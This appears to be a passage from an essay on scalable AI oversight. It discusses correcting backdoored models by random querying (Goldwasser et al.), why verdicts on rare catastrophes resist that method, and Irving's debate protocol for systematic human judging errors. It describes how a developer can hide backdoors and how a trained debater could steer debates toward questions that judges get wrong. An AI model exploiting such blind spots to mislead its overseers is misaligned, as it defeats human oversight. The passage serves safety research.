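When the polynomial has several variables, x and u are lists of numbers and the questions lie on a random line through x. Along any line, a polynomial of degree d reduces to a polynomial in one variable of degree at most d, so its values at d + 1 points determine it everywhere on the line, including at x.

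The points are related, but each one on its own is equally likely to be any input. If the judge is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that at least one of the d + 1 answers is wrong is therefore at most (d + 1)ε, even if an adversary chose where the errors lie. For d = 3 and ε = 1%, this bound is 4%. Repeating the procedure on 13 random lines, which takes 52 questions, and using the most common result reduces the chance of error to below one in a million. These bounds hold for every input, including those the judge always gets wrong.

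Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this idea against backdoors, which are flaws that a dishonest developer hides in a model. Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, but random questions can correct for them without finding them. When the inputs are real numbers from a limited region, an ordinary random line may leave the region, so the researchers choose d + 1 points on a line through x so that each is evenly distributed over the region.

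Their method needs the model to be accurate on all but a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs, or about 1.7% for d = 3. It also magnifies small inaccuracies in the answers by a factor of order (nd²)^d, where n is the number of features. For n = 100 and d = 3, this factor is about 730 million, so the model must be extremely precise on the inputs where it must be accurate.

Asking about inputs close to x would avoid most of that magnification, and a common defence against altered images averages over nearby inputs. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can corrupt a model on all the inputs near a chosen one without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. A judge's blind spot may likewise cover every history similar to the one in question.

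### Why verdicts on catastrophes may lack this structure

Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average. Their security assumption is that the right answers are close to a polynomial or have some other suitable structure. Verdicts on rare catastrophes can't be polynomials of low degree, because a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is zero on at most a share d/F of inputs, where F is the number of values each variable can take. If 0 means acceptable and 1 means catastrophic, then with F = 101 and d = 3, a polynomial that ever flagged anything would flag at least 97% of histories.

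The difficulty extends beyond polynomials. If one history in a million is catastrophic, a judge that accepts every history is wrong about only one in a million. If a correction uses 52 questions, each equally likely to be about any history, the chance that any of this judge's answers differs from a perfect judge's is at most 0.0052%. The correction would therefore almost always accept the history being judged, even if it is catastrophic.

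Histories also don't form lines in any useful sense. Adding random numbers to the record of a drive produces a record that no car could have generated, and a judge's error rate on real drives doesn't show how reliable its answers about such records would be.

The technique is more promising for quantities that a verdict depends on. For instance, a car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so designers could correct a judge's estimates of that distance and apply the safety limit themselves. They would still need another way to decide whether the driver should have seen the child.

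### Irving's proposal for human errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute considers what to do when human judges make systematic errors. In debate, a proposed way to supervise advanced AI, two AI systems argue over a claim and break it into smaller questions until a person can answer one. Irving describes the theory behind debate in terms of a long computation that would give a safe answer if carried out in full, with people answering the questions at the ends of its branches. Debate is a way to skip most of the steps. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, the computation has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

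Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, measured over some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which questions those are. In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions with total probability at most ε under μ, and replace the person's answer with any answer he likes whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument for the claim holds up against the worst possible errors on a set of that size.

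If Alice claims that a history is acceptable, the protocol guards against missed catastrophes but causes false alarms. Even when the history is acceptable, Bob can defeat her claim if its defence depends on a few key answers. Her argument succeeds only if it can draw on many different questions, as an argument for the value of a polynomial can.

Irving points out that the protocol depends heavily on μ. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally receive, but a trained debater could steer every debate towards the other 1%. Designers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

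Bob's set of questions may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking the copy about each question as it arises. Designers can sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε on questions when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, designers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. He conceded that this method chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

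Dai also doubted that many claims have a robust argument. His example was whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could reject all the relevant ones. The same could be true of a single drive among millions, unless μ is limited to questions relevant to that drive.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought a single ε was too simple a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people check the work of more capable AI systems.

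A year later, Irving and three colleagues returned to the problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They argue that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems that took over this research could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even without intending to deceive. The post version of the paper adds that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, such a method may count ten answers that rest on the same mistaken belief as ten separate reasons to call a history safe.
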